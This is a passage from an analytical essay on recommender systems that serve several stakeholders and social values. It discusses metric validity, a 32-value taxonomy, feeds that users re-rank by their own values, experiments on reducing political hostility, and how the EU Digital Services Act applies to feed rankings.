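and it should be close to zero. If recruiters contact 30 of 200 qualified women and 60 of 300 qualified men, the gap is 15% minus 20%, or −5 percentage points. But the recommender might have suggested both groups equally often to recruiters who preferred men. The paper's explanation refers to the chance that the system suggests a candidate, while its formula counts the candidates recruiters contact. An evaluator would need both numbers to know whether to fix the software or talk to the recruiters.

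These are flaws in the examples, which Burke and colleagues offer only as illustrations, and checking each metric with the people concerned might well expose them. The procedure is useful mainly because it requires somebody to write down why a metric stands for a goal. Writing down the reason makes a bad link easier to spot, but doesn't ensure that the link is good.

### Missing data and shared mistakes

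The data needed to do this is scarce. Public datasets contain almost no information about providers and rarely include prices or profits, which is why Jannach and Adomavicius had to assign films random profits in their simulation. Few companies publish the effect of recommendations on revenue, partly because the figures are confidential. Even Tencent's researchers had to use star ratings as a proxy for value when they tested *UniVA* on public Amazon data, because it contains no bids. Consultation also takes time that staff may not have. Burke and colleagues cite research on fairness in industry which found that practitioners had little opportunity to consult widely, even when they thought it worthwhile.

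The existing research may be less solid than it seems. KInIT examined five publications on recommenders with several objectives and found that errors in logic and programming had spread from one to the next through shared code. The papers appeared to confirm one another because they contained the same mistakes. KInIT distinguishes reproducing a result, which can mean rerunning somebody's code, from replicating it, which means rebuilding the method independently. Sharing code makes reproduction easy but can discourage replication.

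Five papers are too few to show how common this is in multi-stakeholder research. But Bekavac and Mayer cite Hidasi and Czapp, who found a similar problem in recommender research in general, with later papers copying flawed test procedures from earlier ones without examining them. The risk is probably greater in multi-stakeholder research, because few teams have suitable data and code, so other teams have good reason to borrow theirs.

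## Which values beyond the parties' own interests should count, and who decides?

A recommendation can suit the user, the provider and the platform and still harm someone else. Suppose a video wrongly claims that a vaccine is dangerous. The viewer finds it gripping, its creator gains an audience and the platform sells an advertisement. If the viewer then refuses the vaccine and infects a neighbour, the neighbour suffers a harm that none of the three parties has any reason to consider. Stray and colleagues give a milder example, a system that sends crowds to a once little-known place.

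Economists call such effects externalities, and they are the main reason to count safety and informed public debate even when no party asks for them. Everyone gains if other voters understand the national budget, but each voter gains very little from reading about it, so clicks on budget stories will understate the value of reading them. The case for privacy and autonomy rests more on principle. Many people would object if a platform guessed from their viewing that they had a disease, even if it then recommended information that helped them.

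Stray and colleagues argue that a recommender needs an objective, which a list of harms to avoid doesn't supply. For example, a news service that removes every false story still has to choose among thousands of true ones.

### A list of 32 values

Stray and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary and did not claim their list of values was universal. They started from four existing compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large BBC study of users, a collection of well-being measures and a procedure for ethical engineering. About 40 people then discussed the draft at a workshop. They came from organisations in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups. Of the 29 who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 were from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The researchers added values that participants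 raised, then merged and edited the entries.

| Theme | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Usefulness | Usefulness, control, agency |
| Well-being | Well-being, connection, physical health, mental health, community, recognition, self-expression, care, personal growth, inspiration, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy, freedom of expression, liberty, fairness, accessibility, transparency, accountability |
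| Public discourse | Accuracy, diversity, knowledge, civic engagement, tolerance |
| Safety | Safety |
| Society | Progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability, duty |

Nearly all the workshop participants were based in the United States. The researchers tried to correct for this by drawing on sources such as African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds between people, but reading such sources is a weak substitute for asking people from other countries. Several of the researchers also worked for companies that run recommenders, including Meta, Google and Spotify. This gave them practical knowledge that academics usually lack, and perhaps some reluctance to list values their employers would find expensive. The values in the last row did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, either at the workshop or in the literature, but a different group might have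 ranked them higher.

### From diversity to a different ranking

Stray and colleagues use diversity in a news recommender to show how a value becomes part of a working system. In their example, the designers want readers to understand several political perspectives. Showing readers more varied articles will achieve this only if they currently see too little variety and more variety makes them more tolerant. The evidence on both points is mixed, so the designers first look for ways the change could backfire, such as readers rejecting the other side's views more firmly after seeing them.

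Next the designers need an indicator, so they pay raters to judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives. They use these judgments to train a model that predicts how raters would judge any new list. The designers could then show related articles from other viewpoints under each story, or they could change the ranking itself. Changing the ranking takes more computing, because diversity is a property of the whole list and the system can't score articles one at a time.

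The team then runs offline tests and an A/B test on the new version. If diversity rises but engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. After launch, the team limits how far later changes may reduce diversity, so that another team's improvement doesn't undo the work. It also surveys readers to learn whether they have become more tolerant.

That last check is the most important and the easiest to skip. The indicator measures lists of articles, so a platform can raise it for years without changing what happens to readers, which is what the value concerns.

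### Agreement on words, disagreement on meaning

Value-sensitive design, the tradition behind this work, combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies the people affected and the values at stake, empirical work studies how those people understand the values, and technical work examines which features of a system help or hinder them. The 2022 study *Practitioners Versus Users* did the first two for a Chinese platform that sells local services such as restaurant meals. After holding focus groups, the researchers interviewed 20 users and 10 people who built the platform's recommender. They settled on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. They dropped controllability and autonomy because the interviewees paid them little attention.

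Both groups cared about all five but often meant different things by them. On fairness, the practitioners thought about the whole marketplace, such as whether similar shops got similar exposure, while users worried about inappropriate promotion and being charged more than other customers. On privacy, the practitioners emphasised that they removed identifying details from the data. Some users didn't mind sharing data, but others disliked the system inferring things about them at all, which removing those details doesn't address. One user had received repeated threatening calls from a shopkeeper after leaving a bad review.

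Practitioners and users differed most clearly on transparency. The practitioners had attached short explanations to recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users either had never noticed these explanations or found them useless. They were more interested in knowing which personal data the system used and in getting an explanation when something went wrong. Users also wanted more variety than the practitioners gave them, and one complained that personalisation "only leads me to eat what I have eaten".

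Interviews with thirty people on one platform can't show how common these views are, and the users were all between 20 and 40. People may also care less about autonomy when choosing lunch than when reading about an election. But the interviews show that people can agree on a list of values and still disagree about what the system should do.

Project HERMES also found that different groups emphasised different values. KInIT sorted groups by how strongly the recommender affected them and how much influence they had over its design, and gave priority to those who were strongly affected but had little influence. Participants rated 31 values, adapted from the list by Stray and colleagues, on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group. Developers preferred what they could measure, business staff stressed the organisation's goals and efficiency, and outside groups stressed users'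 well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. KInIT's summary doesn't report the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how large these differences were. But they match each group's role closely enough to suggest that whoever runs the consultation can influence its result by choosing whom to invite.

### Do ordinary recommenders already reflect people's values?

If people's values affect what they choose, a recommender that learns from those choices might serve their values without being told about them. Doting (2026) tested this on data from the book site Goodreads in *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Doting used ten basic values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, achievement and hedonism, and a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to them. Doting counted these words in each user's reviews to estimate which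 values mattered most to that user, and in the descriptions of the recommended books to see which values they expressed.

Kendall's τ between the two orderings averaged 0.24 across four standard recommenders, so the orderings agreed on about 62% of pairs of values (ignoring ties). Doting then gave each recommender the users' value profiles as an extra input.

| Method | τ without value profiles | τ with value profiles | Change in accuracy (NDCG, top ten) |
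| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar users (UserKNN) | 0.269 | 0.327 | -46% |
| Matrix factorisation (BPRMF), equal training | 0.336 | 0.352 | -1% |
| Neural network using extra features (DeepFM) | 0.133 | 0.128 | -44% |
| Model of the order in which people read (SASRec) | 0.289 | 0.327 | -30% |

The match rose for three of the four methods, but accuracy usually fell a lot. Matrix factorisation gained 5% from value profiles when both versions had equal training. The first comparison had shown a gain of 31% because the version with value profiles had trained for 70 rounds and the ordinary one for only 20. Extra training alone raised the ordinary version from 0.269 to 0.336, much more than the value profiles added. The similar-users method also began to recommend books that were on average almost twice as popular, which would hurt lesser-known authors.

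The measure is questionable because a review of a war novel will contain words about power and danger whatever its writer believes. A "value profile" may therefore partly reflect which books someone reads. If so, some of the match between profiles and recommendations only shows that the systems recommend similar books.

### Feeds ranked by the values users choose

A more direct way to learn people's values is to ask. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that lets users of X pick values from a library and re-rank about 70 posts from their feed in real time. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested a similar idea with the 19 values in a newer version of Schwartz's theory. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user sets a weight between -1 and 1 for each. The score of post i is

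$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k \, v_{ik}$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the post's score on value k and $w_k$ is the user's weight. This is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms use for engagement, except that the user sets the weights. Suppose a post about flood volunteers scores 6 for caring and 1 for wealth, and a post about a new sports car scores 0 and 5. A user who gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth -0.5 sees the volunteers first (5.5 against -2.5). With the weights swapped, the car comes first (5 against -2).

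In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time after moving one slider and 62% after moving several.

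So the controls change the feed in ways people can see, though the effect is less clear when they ask for several things at once. Recognising a feed doesn't show that people prefer it, and each person used the system in only one session. The new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (average τ = 0.06), which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see.

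They also report that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feeds and conclude that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. That may be true, but the experiments had no chronological feed for comparison, so the reason may instead be that people post a lot about pleasure and novelty.

### Feeds ranked for a social aim

Other researchers have changed people's feeds to serve an aim that the users did not choose, usually less hostility between political parties. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with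 at least four of these features made up about 11% of what participants saw.

A browser extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group. These participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment that showed people more such posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. People also reported less anger while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though the experiment could have missed small effects.

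The largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second did this and also ranked insults and outrage lower. The others added posts that challenge stereotypes of each party, posts likely to interest both parties, or news from reliable outlets.

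Averaged over the five, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-run rise in the United States. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (-0.038 standard deviations).

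The fall in hostility was only just statistically significant. With ten main outcomes, there would be roughly a 40% chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them had really changed (treating the outcomes as independent). However, all five rankings moved the index in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size, both of which make a real effect more likely. The effect could also be larger across a whole platform, because writers would have less reason to post hostile material and the change would reach phones, which the extension could not.

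An indicator can change without a change in the value it stands for. The ranking that added news made news as much as 15% of people's feeds, but their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve. This ranking reduced hostility but also lowered users' ratings of their experience. The ranking that lowered insults and outrage reduced hostility about as much, with no significant loss of satisfaction, so it looks like the better choice for a platform that wants both less hostility and satisfied users.

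### Users, platforms, editors or assemblies

Somebody has to decide whether less hostility is worth a slightly worse experience. Stray and colleagues explain what a company can do once it has chosen a value to promote, but they describe choosing that value as a major open problem.

Users have the best claim to decide about their own feeds, partly because their reasons differ in ways no central rule can anticipate. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted all unreliable posts removed, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could discuss it with them. But few people change the settings they already have. Users also can't settle matters that affect others, since the neighbour in the vaccine example can't adjust anyone else's feed. One proposal is to let each user change how much they see of a value only within a range based on what the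 rest of the population sees, so that nobody can filter out an opposing value completely.

A platform can change every feed at once, and it has the data to see the effects. It also has a stake in which values count, and when promoting a value reduces engagement, its own staff usually decide whether to accept the loss. Central rules can also have unintended effects. Members of minority groups have reported that platforms treated their posts as hate speech when they were quoting abuse to condemn it.

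Professional editors have more experience of this kind of judgment. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster, for instance, rate each story's importance, how long it will stay relevant and its public-service value. People can also hold a public broadcaster to its public mission, but editors don't agree on what that mission requires. Stray and colleagues note that diversity in news can mean giving readers more choice, encouraging them to take part in politics, making them more tolerant or challenging those in power, and each meaning calls for a different metric. Research also suggests that news algorithms don't select less diverse stories than human editors do. Rating by hand, which works for a newsroom, isn't feasible for billions of posts.

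The people affected can also deliberate together. In one project, representatives of the groups involved helped define the ranking for a system that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Other proposals include juries of users and citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public studies a question and recommends an answer. Deliberation is probably the fairest method where the groups are few and easy to identify, as in food donation. For a social network with users in a hundred countries, the organisers would have to decide which countries' citizens to invite, and the platform could ignore the result unless a law or contract bound it.

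### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act covers services that publish material supplied by their users, such as social networks, video-sharing sites and marketplaces. A film service that licenses its own catalogue would generally fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't tell platforms which values to maximise, but it places four main duties on recommenders:

- **Disclosure (Article 27).** All but small platforms must explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. If users can choose between rankings, the control must be easy to reach from the feed.
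- **A feed without profiling (Article 38).** Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user.
- **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, very large platforms must assess the serious risks that their services create, including through recommenders. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.
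- **Mitigation (Article 35).** They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.

The Act therefore divides authority. Legislators chose which risks must be addressed, the platform chooses the remedy, the European Commission judges whether the remedy is adequate, and users can refuse profiling. But a feed without profiling need not reflect anyone's values, since a list of the most popular videos would satisfy the Act.

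Enforcement against rankings is still at an early stage. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a provisional finding about the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed shows users more and more of what they have already watched (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission found both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards inadequate. It also objected that the system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a sign of interest, which makes the case partly a legal challenge to revealed preference.

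TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists earlier provisional findings on addictive design in February 2026 and on the protection of minors in July. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from a German campaign group, counts five provisional findings against TikTok in all and criticizes the lack of far-reaching consequences for the company. The commitments in the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* concern users' reports and complaints and do not change Meta's ranking.

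### Neutrality, conflict and free choice

Some people want platforms to remain neutral on such questions. The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral, since even chronological order favours people who post often. This is correct, but it doesn't make every ranking equally legitimate. A feed that shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows leaves the platform very little discretion, while a feed that promotes tolerance leaves it a great deal. A platform that uses its discretion owes people a better justification than that no ranking is neutral.

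Critics can also object that lists of values hide conflicts. A table can include both free expression and safety, but a platform that lets people say anything will leave some users feeling threatened. Stray and colleagues acknowledge these tensions, and Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle so that opposing ones, such as caring and achievement, face each other. Sliders also force a user to put numbers on the trade-off. The objection still applies when an organisation adopts a list and does nothing further. The practitioners and the users of the Chinese platform could both accept "fairness" until somebody had to write the metric. A list works best as a check for forgotten values, and people then still have to argue over each metric and what the platform will give up for it.

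The most serious worry is that imposed values threaten free choice. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives reason for this worry, because the same classifier made people warmer or colder towards their opponents, depending on how the researchers used it. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A government or a platform owner could use such a tool to promote obedience as easily as tolerance.

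Defenders can reply that lowering a post is milder than removing it, and that participants could still find the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. They can add that engagement ranking already affects people's feelings without their consent, so leaving it alone doesn't protect their freedom, and that freedom to choose one's own feed doesn't include a right to endanger others. These replies are persuasive where the harm to others is clear, as with a false medical claim. They are weaker for political feeling, because people reasonably disagree about how warmly they ought to regard their opponents. A platform could address much of the worry by publishing its aim and letting users switch the feed off. But the most hostile users might be the first to do so, which would leave the feed with the least effect on the people it was meant to change.
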